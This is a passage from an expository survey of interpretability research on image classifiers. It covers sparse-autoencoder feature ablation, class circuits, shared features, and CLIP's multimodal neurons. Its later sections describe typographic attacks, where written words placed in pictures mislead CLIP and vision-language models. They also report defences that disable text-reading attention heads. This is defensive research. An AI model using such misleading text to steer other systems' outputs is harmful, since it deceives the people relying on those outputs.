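Blurring a region is weaker evidence about a feature because the region usually activates many features. Suppose landing gear, an engine and part of the fuselage appear in the same region, and their features add 0.1, 1.9 and 2.5 to the correct logit. Blurring the region lowers the logit by 4.5, and an analyst studying any one of the three features would attribute the whole drop to that feature. Blurring can also produce an image unlike any in the training data, as Sharma acknowledges, so part of the drop may not be due to lost evidence.

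Removing a feature avoids these problems but can underestimate how much a part such as landing gear matters if the SAE has divided it among several similar features. Sharma gives this as a likely reason for the small effects and suggests removing groups of related features. Removing about 46 features, at 0.098 each, would match the average drop from blurring a 3 × 3 region if their effects simply add up. Only averaging and the classifier's final layers come after the SAE, so one could estimate every feature's contribution for a given picture and count how many are needed.

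The effects are small, but they were larger for features specific to one family. Removing any one of the four features with at least 98% of their top patches from one family lowered the margin by 0.114 to 0.352. Removing any one of the other four lowered it by 0.043 or less. Removing the airliner-window feature lowered the correct logit by 0.074 but the margin by only 0.016, presumably because the logits of rival airliners fell too. This feature resembles V-shape in the made-up cat and car classifier, which raised both logits and didn't help to choose between them. With only eight hand-picked features, these results are only suggestive, but they are what we would expect if features shared between families do little to separate them.

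As a control for feature removal, Sharma removed a randomly chosen feature, which had almost no effect. Most features are probably inactive on a given picture, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Removing a feature that was equally active on the same picture would have been a better control.

### Removing groups of features in CLIP

Other researchers have removed many SAE features at once and then measured accuracy. They mostly used CLIP, which can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a hen" and choosing the closest one.

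Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, trained an SAE with 49,152 features on a late layer of CLIP. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.25% to 64.82% when they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and to 0.1%, the level of guessing among 1,000 classes, when they switched off every feature. Switching off the features most often active for each class cut accuracy severely, while switching off the same number of random features had little effect until the number was large. A group of features can therefore have a large effect on accuracy even when single features do not, as in the aircraft classifier.

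The number of features that matter also depends on the SAE. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) kept only the top features active and measured accuracy on ImageNet. With a standard ReLU SAE, accuracy was 3.12% with one feature, 34.87% with 50 and 63.67% with all 49,152. With the paper's own design, 50 features gave 59.95%. Evidence that looks widely distributed in one SAE can look fairly concentrated in another, so Sharma's small effects may reflect the SAE as much as the classifier.

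Removing spurious features, which predict the label in the data but are not part of what the label means, can also improve accuracy. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tested this on celebrity portraits, where hair colour can mislead a classifier that predicts whether a person is labelled male or female. They set to zero the features that were more active on pictures of blond people than on the others. Accuracy on the group that CLIP handled worst rose from 77.78% to 81.11%, and overall accuracy rose slightly. Switching off CLIP's own neurons, chosen the same way, barely helped. For birds pasted onto misleading land or water backgrounds, the worst group's accuracy rose only from 22.43% to 24.61%.

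These results come from the best of twelve layers, so they probably overstate the method's benefit. The portrait gain is also small in absolute terms. All the reported percentages for that group are multiples of 1/180, which suggests that it contained 180 pictures. If so, the improvement came from six of them. In a larger intervention, Joseph and colleagues switched off 495 features that respond to writing, about 1% of the dictionary, because a word written on a picture can mislead CLIP. Accuracy rose from 54% to 79% on one set of pictures with misleading words, and fell by 0.7 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

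Joseph and colleagues also steered features, which means setting them to a chosen value instead of removing them. They set each feature to 150 on every patch and checked which of 5,000 words CLIP then matched to the pictures. Of 12,000 features, 1,322 reliably favoured one word or a small group of words. A "dragon" feature moved all the probability to "dragon". But a value that high may never occur in a real picture, so steering shows how a feature can affect the output but doesn't measure how much it contributed to an ordinary decision.

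Lim and colleagues found a case where the labels changed although the most active features stayed almost the same. They compared CLIP with a version adapted to a particular task by learning extra inputs while the original weights stayed fixed. On one set of flower classes, this adaptation raised accuracy from 56.32% to 88.07%. About 11 features per class were prominent in both versions, with only about one change for every 50 classes. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mainly changes which labels the features support. However, the SAE was trained only on the original CLIP, so it might have lacked features for anything new that the adapted version detected.

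### Random networks and retrained SAEs

Sharma judged the features by looking at their top patches and the SAE by how well it reconstructed activations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that such measures can look good even when the underlying network has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights.

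For each SAE, a language model described 100 features based on texts that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether the highlighted words in new examples were the ones that had activated the feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, random networks scored close to trained ones. When Heap and colleagues fed the trained model random noise in place of its word vectors, the scores fell to about chance.

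A random network can preserve structure from its input. If a word always enters the network as the same vector, an SAE can learn a feature for that word even though the network hasn't learned to use it. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to fire on one or a few specific words, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. They recommend that researchers routinely repeat the analysis on a randomized network, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from training.

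Sharma reports no control with a random network. Such a control would mean giving ConvNeXt random weights, training an identical SAE on it and asking people to interpret features from both SAEs without knowing which was which. Even a random convolutional network could respond consistently to a row of windows, which is a regular pattern of dark dots. The control would also strengthen the blurring test, since one could blur the regions picked by the random network's features and measure the trained classifier's logits. If the logits fell about as much as when the trained network's features picked the regions, the SAE would mainly be finding busy parts of the aircraft, where any blurring lowers the logits.

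In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a different test, randomizing the SAE instead of the network. They froze parts of SAEs at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest on language models. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, against 0.72. In artificial data where the true features were known, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of them while reproducing about 71% of the variation. Sharma's 99.78% is much higher, but reproducing the data accurately doesn't guarantee the right features, as the two descriptions of the vector (2.2, 1.6) show.

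One recent test does separate trained SAEs from random ones. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five SAEs on the same layer of an image encoder, each from a different random start, and paired their features by direction. Li removed a feature, separately removed its partner in another SAE, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output, δ and δ′:

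error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖².

The sums run over test pictures. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, so a partner with the same effect at half the strength would just pass.

The pass rates for pairs in three settings were 12%, 41% and 70%. None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the other SAE's directions were random. Similar directions were not enough for a pair to pass, since 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching weights failed in the setting with the lowest pass rate. That setting also had the densest SAEs, with about 552 features active at a time, compared with 76 in the setting where 70% passed. However, the settings also differed in other ways.

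Sharma trained only one SAE, so nobody knows which of the eight aircraft features would reappear in another. One could apply Li's test by retraining the SAE from several random starts and removing each feature's closest match. If removing the match for the Boeing 747 feature lowered the margin by about 0.35 every time, it would be reasonable to treat the feature as part of how the classifier recognizes a 747. If the effect disappeared with a new random start, the feature would be specific to one SAE's description of the classifier.

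## Image classes that share features and circuits

In the aircraft classifier, features that several families shared seemed to do little to distinguish those families. That result concerned eight individual features, but a label depends on many features and the connections between them, and two classes can share a large part of both.

### A circuit for each class

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that performs an identifiable part of its computation. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) extracted circuits for individual ImageNet classes from two vision transformers: a ViT-B trained on ImageNet's labels, and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

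The components are attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) and blocks of neurons. Each component adds its output to a residual stream, as in Llama. A connection, or edge, is one component's contribution to the input of a later component.

To find the circuit for "zebra", the researchers start with 128 zebra pictures that the network labels correctly. They pair each with a copy in which software has replaced the zebra with a plausible background. Then, one connection at a time, they replace its value on the original picture with its value on the copy and measure the effect on the zebra logit. If the effect is below a threshold, they remove that connection before testing the next. The remaining connections form the circuit.

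Suppose three connections contribute 4, 3 and 1 to the zebra logit on the original picture, and 0, 3 and 0.9 on the copy. Replacing the first connection's contribution with its value from the copy lowers the logit from 8 to 4. Doing the same for the second changes nothing, and for the third lowers the logit by 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2, the circuit keeps only the first connection. It leaves out the second because that connection would also contribute 3 for an empty savannah.

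In the ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections kept accuracy nearly perfect. On the same model, edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each replacement from a gradient, did little better than cutting connections at random. A variant that averages several gradients did better, but needed about ten times as many connections as the new method for comparable accuracy. The new method takes more computing time, since it has to test every connection at least once.

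Accuracy was measured only on images of the circuit's own class. A circuit that labeled every image "zebra" would also score 100%, so the result shows that the circuit is enough to produce the label, but not that it can tell zebras from horses.

### How much the circuits overlap

Żukowska and colleagues compared classes by the overlap (Jaccard index) between their sets of connections. In OpenCLIP, the Pembroke corgi's circuit overlapped much more with the Cardigan corgi's than with the circuits for the revolver or the tench, a fish. The revolver's circuit was most similar to those for the rifle and the assault rifle.

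For scale, two random sets that each contained 10% of the connections would overlap by about 0.05. Circuits for the same class, extracted from different samples of its images, overlapped by only 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers attribute the mismatch to redundancy. If two connections carry the same evidence, removing one has little effect, but the other then becomes indispensable, so small differences between runs can decide which one is kept. When the researchers kept only the connections that appeared in all 20 runs for a class, dog breeds still shared far more connections with each other than with unrelated classes.

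The main text describes circuits for every ImageNet class, but the appendix lists thresholds for only 20 classes, nine of them dogs. The pattern is therefore less certain outside dogs and weapons.

The researchers also extracted circuits for telling two classes apart. Most of the connections in these circuits also appeared in the circuits of both classes, although the criterion was loose, because a connection qualified if it had appeared in any of a class's runs. A shared connection can still help to separate two classes because it carries a whole vector. For example, a connection that carries (3, 1) for a church and (1, 3) for a petrol pump belongs to both circuits, but a later component can easily distinguish the two. Overlap between circuits therefore shows that two classes use the same connections, but not that they activate the same features.

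An intervention gives some evidence that related classes share parts of their circuits. One benchmark inserts words for dangerous objects into captions and measures how often a model matches the altered captions to harmless pictures. OpenCLIP did so 11.68% of the time. Suppressing danger-related directions along the revolver, assault rifle or rifle circuit lowered the rate to 5.69%, 5.15% or 4.86%, respectively. Doing the same along an equal number of random connections lowered it to about 9%. Suppression had similar effects in all three weapon circuits, as one would expect if they have much in common, though three separate circuits could also have had similar effects.

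### Fifty features for hundreds of classes

*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM), a classifier that, unlike those two transformers, is designed so that classes share features. A QPM gives each class at most five features from a small pool. Every weight in the last layer is 1 or 0, so a class's logit is the sum of its features' activations.

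In one version, 396 classes share 50 features, and each feature belongs to about 40 classes. If every class needed five features of its own, 50 features would be enough for only ten classes. With sharing, 50 features can form about 2.1 million different sets of five.

To build a QPM, the researchers first train an ordinary network, adding a term to the loss that encourages its features to differ. An optimization program then picks the pool of features and assigns them to classes they correlate with. Finally, the researchers keep these assignments fixed and train the network further, so that each feature adapts to its classes.

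During this last stage, a feature should activate strongly for any picture from its classes. If those classes all have striped wings, detecting stripes is enough. On ImageNet, however, each feature is used for about 100 classes, and no person could name one thing that matters equally to all of them. The feature can still activate for all these classes by responding to any of several things, which makes it polysemantic. Norrenbrock and colleagues argue that superposition isn't involved, because a last layer that only adds up a few features can't recover concepts from overlapping directions.

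A feature that responds to unrelated things can raise the logit of an unrelated class. Suppose F1 responds to hooked beaks or headlights and adds its activation to the logits for "eagle" and "hatchback", while F2 responds to feathers and adds its activation to the logits for "eagle" and "gull". A picture of an eagle activates only these two features, each at 3. The logits are 6 for eagle, 3 for gull and 3 for hatchback, although the picture contains nothing like a car. If these are the only classes, eagle gets a probability of 91%. Splitting F1 into a beak feature and a headlight feature would lower the hatchback logit to 0 and raise the probability of eagle to 95%. The gull logit would stay at 3 because gulls also have feathers.

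MonoQPM makes such splits after training. For each feature, it takes the training pictures from that feature's classes that the QPM labels correctly and records what fraction of each channel in the earlier layers is active. It reduces these fractions to one number per picture, chosen to separate the classes, and clusters the numbers. A statistical criterion that penalizes extra clusters sets the number of clusters. Each cluster counts as a concept, and each class keeps only the concepts that its pictures often fall into. Features split into an average of 2.58 concepts for a set of bird photographs and 4.93 for ImageNet.

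For a new picture, MonoQPM finds which of a feature's classes has the highest logit, treats that class's concept as present, and resets the feature's other concepts to their inactive value. This rule never changes the top label, so MonoQPM has the same accuracy as the QPM it came from, and any benefit has to come from the other logits.

The researchers measured that benefit with conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels calibrated to contain the correct one at a chosen rate. On ImageNet, at a rate of 88%, MonoQPM's sets were 66% as large as the QPM's. But splitting did not restore the performance lost by using a small pool. Judging by average loss, the ordinary network typically gave the correct ImageNet label a probability of about 38%, compared with 26% for both the QPM and MonoQPM.

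Norrenbrock and colleagues also trained QPMs on a mixture of 200 bird species and 196 car models. Many features were used for both birds and cars. MonoQPM split every such feature into concepts that contained only birds or only cars, without labels marking which classes were birds and which were cars. This held for three convolutional networks.

The researchers assume that birds and cars have nothing in common except colour, and take the clean split as evidence of separate concepts. But a feature for a single shape, such as Cammarata's V shape, might split just as cleanly if the shape appeared on both birds and cars. The clusters come from activity across whole layers, which would differ between feathers and paintwork whatever the feature itself detected. The smaller prediction sets don't settle the question, because once "eagle" has the highest score, lowering the scores for cars helps whether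 the feature detects one shape or two separate concepts. Norrenbrock and colleagues would accept the split anyway, because they judge it by whether it improves the model's predictions, however people would describe the concepts.

### A separate block of features for each class

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, take the opposite approach and train each feature to belong to one class. They divide a layer's features into equal blocks, one per class, and penalize activity outside the correct block:

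loss = classification loss + λ × (mean of h² over all features outside the correct class's block),

where h is a feature's activation and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A layer with 512 features gives each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, five features of its own, with 12 left over. It couldn't give even one to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but a QPM covers them all with far fewer features.

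The separation is incomplete. If only the correct block were active, about 99% of the features would be at zero on any picture. The actual share was about 58% on CIFAR-100 and 28% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. With ordinary training, the shares were about 11% and less than 2%, respectively. A penalty on squared values is weak when the values are small, so it can shrink stray activity without removing it. Samanta and colleagues also point out that neurons may remain polysemantic within a block, responding to several attributes of the same class.

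They claim this arrangement makes a network more robust to wrong training labels, noisy pictures and adversarial changes, which are small pixel changes chosen to cause mistakes. To test robustness to wrong labels, they randomly corrupted up to 90% of the training labels, then measured how accurately a linear classifier could label pictures from the network's features.

| Data and share of corrupted labels | Ordinary training | Contrastive learning | CCAR |
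|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, none | 74.46% | 75.65% | 75.69% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | 52.74% | 72.34% | 74.21% |
| ImageNet-100, none | 77.64% | 79.84% | 80.62% |
| ImageNet-100, 90% | 69.08% | 79.50% | 79.98% |

When most labels were wrong, CCAR did much better than ordinary training but only slightly better than contrastive learning, which trains a network to give matching features to altered copies of a picture. On ImageNet-100 with 90% of labels corrupted, its lead over contrastive learning was 0.48 points, less than the reported margin of error. Contrastive learning doesn't reserve features for classes, so most of this robustness evidently doesn't depend on reserving them.

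CCAR did better than ordinary training on images altered by random noise or by a one-step attack that shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. The two did about equally well under a stronger attack that takes 20 smaller steps.

The paper's proof helps to explain this. Write h for the list of features, w_y for the weights of the correct class and w_k for those of a rival. If each class's weights lie within its own block, the rival can't overtake as long as any change to h is shorter than

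(w_y · h) / ‖w_y − w_k‖.

This protects against changes to the features, but a small change to the pixels can cause a large change in the features. The protection also doesn't require separate blocks. In any linear last layer, the safe distance is the gap between the two logits divided by ‖w_y − w_k‖. A feature with equal weights for both classes, like V-shape in the made-up cat and car classifier, affects neither the gap nor ‖w_y − w_k‖.

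### Combinations of shared concepts

If several classes share a concept, a classifier can still tell them apart by combining that concept with others. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for the smallest combinations of concepts that explain a model's behavior. They take directions for 150 to 300 concepts from CLIP's text encoder and measure how far the model's internal representation of an image points towards each one (a positive strength) or away from it (a negative one). They erase a concept by setting its strength to zero.

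An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the label when the analyst erases all the others. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the label. For some pictures of ships, keeping only "harbour", with a positive strength, preserved the label. Erasing both a positive "bay" and a negative "countryside" changed the label for some ship pictures. Erasing a negative concept can remove evidence for the label, because the negative strength of "countryside" may have counted in favour of "ship".

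The second set is minimal, so erasing either concept alone leaves the label unchanged. Suppose "ship" leads "truck" by 3 points. "Bay" and the negative "countryside" each add 2 points to that lead, and other concepts subtract 1. Erasing one of the two reduces the lead to 1, and erasing both puts "truck" ahead by 1. Neither concept is specific to ships, since a bay could surround a seabird and most living rooms look nothing like countryside. Fewer kinds of picture fit both concepts.

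A single picture can have hundreds or thousands of such explanations. In most cases Canizales and colleagues studied, ten or fewer were enough to cover every picture, and those with one or two concepts tended to apply most widely. Some explanations were odd, such as a common one for CLIP's "ship" label that combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". CLIP may associate sausages with ships, or the direction named "sausage" may overlap with something more relevant.

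To keep the search manageable, the researchers assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the label away from the original one. They report evidence for this, but the assumption can fail when the restored concept favours a rival class. If "boat" favours "ship" over "truck" by 1 point and "road" favours "truck" over "ship" by 1.5, the classifier labels a representation with only "boat" as "ship", and restoring "road" changes the label to "truck". The classifier may still label the original picture "ship" because of its other concepts.

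### When sharing leads to confusion

Sharing features between classes is normal and efficient, and classes can share most of their features as long as the rest separate them. In a QPM, the gap between two classes' logits depends only on the features that only one of them has.

Suppose each class has five features, each with an activation of 3 when present and 0 when absent, and a class's score is the sum of those activations. On a picture of class A, A outscores class B by 15 if the classes share no features and by 3 if they share four. If the network misses one feature that only A has and wrongly detects one that only B has, the lead of 15 falls to 9, but the lead of 3 becomes a deficit of 3. Errors should therefore be most likely where few features separate two classes, or where those features are unreliable. The network can still distinguish classes that share four features if it always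 detects the fifth correctly.

The evidence that overlap predicts confusion in real classifiers is limited. *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification* (2026) studies a ResNet-50 that can give a picture several labels. For three classes that the network often confuses with others, the paper lists the most frequent confusions alongside measures of shared concepts. In one setting, the network confused "person" with "car" and "chair". The paper links such patterns to things that often appear together in photographs, so the classes may share scenes more than they share appearance. Starting with highly confused classes also leaves out pairs with high overlap that the network rarely confuses, which would test the idea best.

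Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, provide indirect evidence that shared features lead classifiers to confuse classes. They measured the similarity of ImageNet classes by the cosine similarity of their last-layer weights, averaged over ten classifiers. They then removed the objects from pictures and had classifiers label the backgrounds. About 25% of the wrong labels were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one, and across 35 models this was 8.9 times the rate expected by chance. Classes with similar weights use the last layer's features in similar ways, but the study didn't measure which features were active, and about three quarters of the wrong labels were for less similar classes.

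In another experiment, Bersch and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds taken from pictures of other classes. Accuracy was highest when the background came from a similar class, and fell by 9 to 19 percentage points as the classes became less similar. This shows a benefit of sharing, because backgrounds from similar classes should have been the hardest if shared evidence mainly caused confusion. Perhaps a farmyard is evidence for both "cock" and "hen", and so favors "hen" over the hundreds of classes that don't belong in a farmyard.

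Żukowska and colleagues write in their introduction that their circuits can correct confusions between similar classes, but the corrections they report involve misleading words in pictures and captions. They don't compare circuit overlap with the number of confusions, which one could do by ranking pairs of dog breeds on both. A correlation would still not show that sharing causes the mistakes, since Pembroke and Cardigan corgis look alike to people too. A more direct test would be to train two versions of a QPM, one in which the same two breeds share three features and one in which they share four, and count how often each version confuses them.

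## A photograph, a drawing and a written word that activate the same neuron

Two breeds of corgi probably share features because they look alike, but images that look nothing alike can also activate the same neuron. In CLIP, the model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, one neuron responds to both a picture of a spider and the printed word "spider". In 2021, a team at OpenAI led by Gabriel Goh described this neuron and many others that respond to one subject in several formats, which the team called multimodal neurons.

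CLIP's Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comics and drawings of the character, and to the written word "spider". Because CLIP responds to writing, it misclassifies an apple as an iPod when someone sticks a paper label reading "iPod" on the apple.

### Why captions link words with objects

CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a vector and one that turns text into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both so that a picture's vector is closer to the vector of its own caption than to those of other captions. A photograph of a tarantula, a page from a Spider-Man comic and the cover of a book about spiders are all likely to have captions that mention spiders, so training favours similar vectors for all three. Similarly, Llama linked password cracking with scripture because "John" was the next word in both contexts.

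OpenAI suggests that abstract visual features may be a natural result of aligning pictures with text. In contrast, a neuron from InceptionV1, which learned only from ImageNet's labels, responds to people's faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. CLIP's responses to different languages also suggest that its captions, which were filtered to be English, influenced its features. The team found neurons that respond to "thank you" in several European languages, but no word in a non-Latin script that activated a neuron for its meaning.

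### Measuring a neuron's response to each format

The team mainly studied a mid-sized CLIP model whose image network is convolutional. They used dataset examples and feature visualization, and also rendered English words as images to find which ones activated each neuron most strongly. They judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons to be interpretable and 18% to be polysemantic. Some of the polysemantic neurons responded to subjects with similar names, such as Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip, which fits Cammarata's later idea of recursive generalization.

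The team published examples of photographs, drawings and words that activate the Spider-Man neuron, but no figures for how much each format contributed to its response. The examples therefore don't show whether a word activates the neuron as strongly as a photograph does. Comparing its average activation on 100 Spider-Man images in each format would answer that, with images of other subjects in the same formats as a baseline.

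The team measured a neuron for Donald Trump more carefully. A person sorted about 650 pictures into categories without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. Of the pictures that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero, more than 90% were related to Trump. The neuron also responded to caricatures and political slogans, and more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence. The 90% figure describes only the pictures that activate the neuron strongly, so it could be just as high even if nine out of ten pictures of Trump did not activate it that much.

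### From the word "iPod" to the label "iPod"

OpenAI approximates the score that CLIP gives to a picture and a class's caption as

score = (x · Wt) / (‖x‖ ‖t‖),

where x is the list of neuron activations for the picture, t is the caption's vector and W is a fixed matrix. The product Wt serves as the class's weights, so anyone can set those weights by writing a caption.

Suppose a made-up version of CLIP has one neuron for apples and one for iPods, with class weights of (1, 0) for "apple" and (0, 1) for "iPod". A plain apple produces activations of (3, 0), so it scores 1 for apple and 0 for iPod. Adding a paper label that reads "iPod" raises the iPod neuron's activation to 4. The activations are now (3, 4), a vector of length 5, and the scores are 3/5 = 0.6 for apple and 4/5 = 0.8 for iPod. The apple neuron is as active as before, but the apple score has fallen because the formula divides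 by the length of the whole vector.

CLIP multiplies its scores by a large constant before turning them into probabilities. With a constant of 20, the made-up classifier would give iPod a probability of 98%. If the word had activated the iPod neuron at only 2, the classifier would have chosen apple, so the error depends on how strongly neurons respond to writing compared with objects.

OpenAI demonstrated the error on a real Granny Smith apple. According to Gizmodo, CLIP assigned higher confidence to the wrong label than it had to the right one. OpenAI also published scores for altered photographs, including a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times, for which CLIP gave iPod a probability of 95.5% and meerkat 0.2%. Writing "pizza" across a picture of a chihuahua raised the probability of pizza to 83.7% and lowered that of chihuahua from 17.5% to 1.5%.

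Each of these scores comes from a single picture, so the team also tested 1,000 ImageNet pictures. This time they used a linear classifier on top of CLIP's features, with weights learned from labelled photographs instead of captions. Writing "trash" on the pictures changed the top label to "waste container" in 95.4% of cases. "Meow" produced "Siamese cat" in 46.5%, and dollar signs produced "piggy bank" in 36.4%. The team had searched for words that worked well, so a typical word would probably work less often.

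The linear classifier's results are good evidence for shared features. "Meow" isn't the name of a class, and the classifier never compared the picture with a caption, so the word could change the label only by altering features that the classifier had learned to use from photographs. "Trash" is a possible exception, because the word may have been written on waste containers in some of the photographs, and the classifier could then have learned to use the writing directly.

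The team changed the pictures and observed the labels, so these experiments show that writing can cause the error. It is an inference that a particular multimodal neuron mediates the effect. OpenAI attributes the piggy-bank error to a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and "$$$", but doesn't report ablating it to see whether the dollar signs still caused the error. In the most direct intervention in the 2021 work, the team raised the activations of emotion neurons on a blank picture and confirmed that the logit for the matching emotion word went up.

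A neuron that responds to a photograph, a drawing and a written word for the same subject is evidence of abstraction, because the three share few visual details. But because it responds to all three, its activation alone doesn't indicate to later parts of the network whether the picture contains the object or only its name. The neuron that makes CLIP good at recognizing a cartoon spider can also lead it to classify the written word as a spider.

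### How often writing still overrides the object

Misleading text on a picture still changes many of a classifier's labels. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote the name of a wrong class on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes and tested five sizes of OpenCLIP on them. Accuracy fell by 23 to 37 percentage points, and even the largest model's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 61.9%.

The text may have caused some of this loss by covering part of the object. In another experiment, they ran a text detector on the altered pictures and blurred whatever it found. The blurred patches still covered the same parts of the pictures, but blurring restored 79–90% of the lost accuracy, so most of the loss came from the writing being legible.

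Many current vision-language models pass the output of a picture network to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models of this kind from 2025. Each model answered 3,166 multiple-choice questions without misleading text and the same number with misleading text, at each of three levels of attack. The table gives the accuracy of one model from each family.

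| Model | No misleading text | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 94.6% | 49.9% | 48.7% | 46.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 95.3% | 63.6% | 60.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 94.9% | 74.1% | 71.3% | 64.5% |

In a separate run, Gemma-3 12B chose the misleading word for 48% to 53% of the attacked pictures. Other wrong answers made up less than 1%, so the writing accounted for nearly all of its mistakes. Newer or larger systems may do better. The problem also extends beyond labels. *QuISE* (2026), which presents a defence, cites studies in which text in a picture changed how models followed instructions.

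Test sets are difficult to compare because their objects, handwriting and lighting differ. *SCAM* (2025) reduces this problem by including photographs of the same scenes with and without a misleading word, plus versions with the word added digitally. Nine people took the photographs with their own phones and wrote the words by hand.

### The attention heads that carry the writing

OpenCLIP's picture network is a vision transformer with an extra token, the class token, which collects information from the patches through attention and becomes the vector for the whole picture. Hufe and colleagues trained linear classifiers on this token at every layer to identify either the object or the written word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network. Accuracy for the word stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half and passed 99% in the last layer. The final vector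 therefore contains information about both, so CLIP may still represent the apple when it labels the picture "iPod".

Hufe and colleagues then looked for attention heads through which the class token attended mainly to patches with text. They switched these heads off one at a time, left a head off if this raised accuracy on the attacked pictures, and stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures would have fallen by one percentage point. They ended up switching off between 4.5% and 10.1% of each model's heads (8 of 144 in the smallest model), which raised accuracy on the attacked pictures by 17 to 22 points.

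They also gradually increased the class token's attention to itself in the selected heads, which left less attention for the patches. The more the class token attended to itself, the less often the misleading word determined the label. This graded effect is good evidence that the selected heads carry information about written words into the final vector.

Switching off the heads also made the models worse at reading. Across all models and both versions of a word-recognition test, accuracy fell by 8.6 to 30.5 points, with the largest drop in the smallest model, from 55.5% to 25.0%. Hufe and colleagues recommend the altered models only where the risk from misleading text outweighs the value of reading. Medicine may be one such case. On one set of skin-lesion pictures, misleading text cut a medical CLIP model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the selected heads restored it to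 81.4%.

In all five models, blurring the text was a better defence than switching off heads. But it requires running a text detector on every picture, and it doesn't show how the network uses writing. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) takes a third approach, which could preserve the network's ability to read. The picture network receives an instruction about what to represent, and telling it to ignore text made it more robust to misleading labels.

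Liu and colleagues found the relevant heads differently, by training a separate sparse dictionary for each head in the last fifth of OpenCLIP's layers. In some heads, most features responded to pictures of similar objects, such as Siamese cats. In others, the pictures that activated a feature had little in common except that they contained writing. In this second group of heads, they redirected attention away from the image patches.

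Average accuracy over five models rose from 45.6% to 82.4% on a set of photographs of everyday objects with misleading sticky notes, and fell from 81.5% to 80.5% on ordinary pictures. The sticky-note set has fewer than 200 photographs, but accuracy also rose on three other sets, by 15 to 18 points on average. A variant that suppressed a head only when its output was unusually strong kept most of the gain and reduced the average drop in accuracy on ordinary pictures to 0.2 points.

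As a control, they suppressed equally large random sets of heads from the same layers, 20 times for each model. The average effect on attacked pictures ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9. Suppressing the selected heads worked better than suppressing the best random set in every model, though only by 0.2 points in the largest. Suppressing random sets also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures much more.

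These heads seem to detect the look of writing more than its meaning. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled characters, a closely related method ranked the heads in almost the same order in a small model and in a similar order in a larger one. The network may process a word's meaning in other components. Suppressing the heads shows that the error depends on them, but it doesn't locate the features that the word "iPod" and the device share.

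The defence was much weaker in models that answer questions. Switching off selected heads in their picture networks raised accuracy on attacked pictures by about 1 to 2 points in Gemma-3 and Qwen3-VL and had almost no effect in InternVL3.5. For Gemma-3 12B, switching off one random set of heads worked about as well as switching off the selected set, except on the hardest pictures. These models pass the tokens for all the patches to the language model, so the writing may reach it through many of them. Hufe and colleagues had warned that protecting only the class token might not be enough for these models.

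### Neurons for a person's face and name

The OpenAI team compared multimodal neurons with neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, a brain region important for memory. Quian Quiroga and colleagues described the human neurons in 2005, using recordings from epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* recounts that one neuron fired for seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not for 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. Researchers later found neurons that also responded to a person's written and spoken name.

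*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 neurons that each responded to exactly one of the pictures shown. Only 86 of them (27%) also responded to the matching written name. Responses can also extend to associated people, as in CLIP. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston neuron also fired for Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

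CLIP's neurons resemble the brain's in what activates them, but not in what they do. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes the brain's neurons as part of a memory system that can quickly form new associations, such as between a person and the place where one met them. CLIP's weights stay fixed while it labels pictures, so it doesn't learn from a single encounter in this way.

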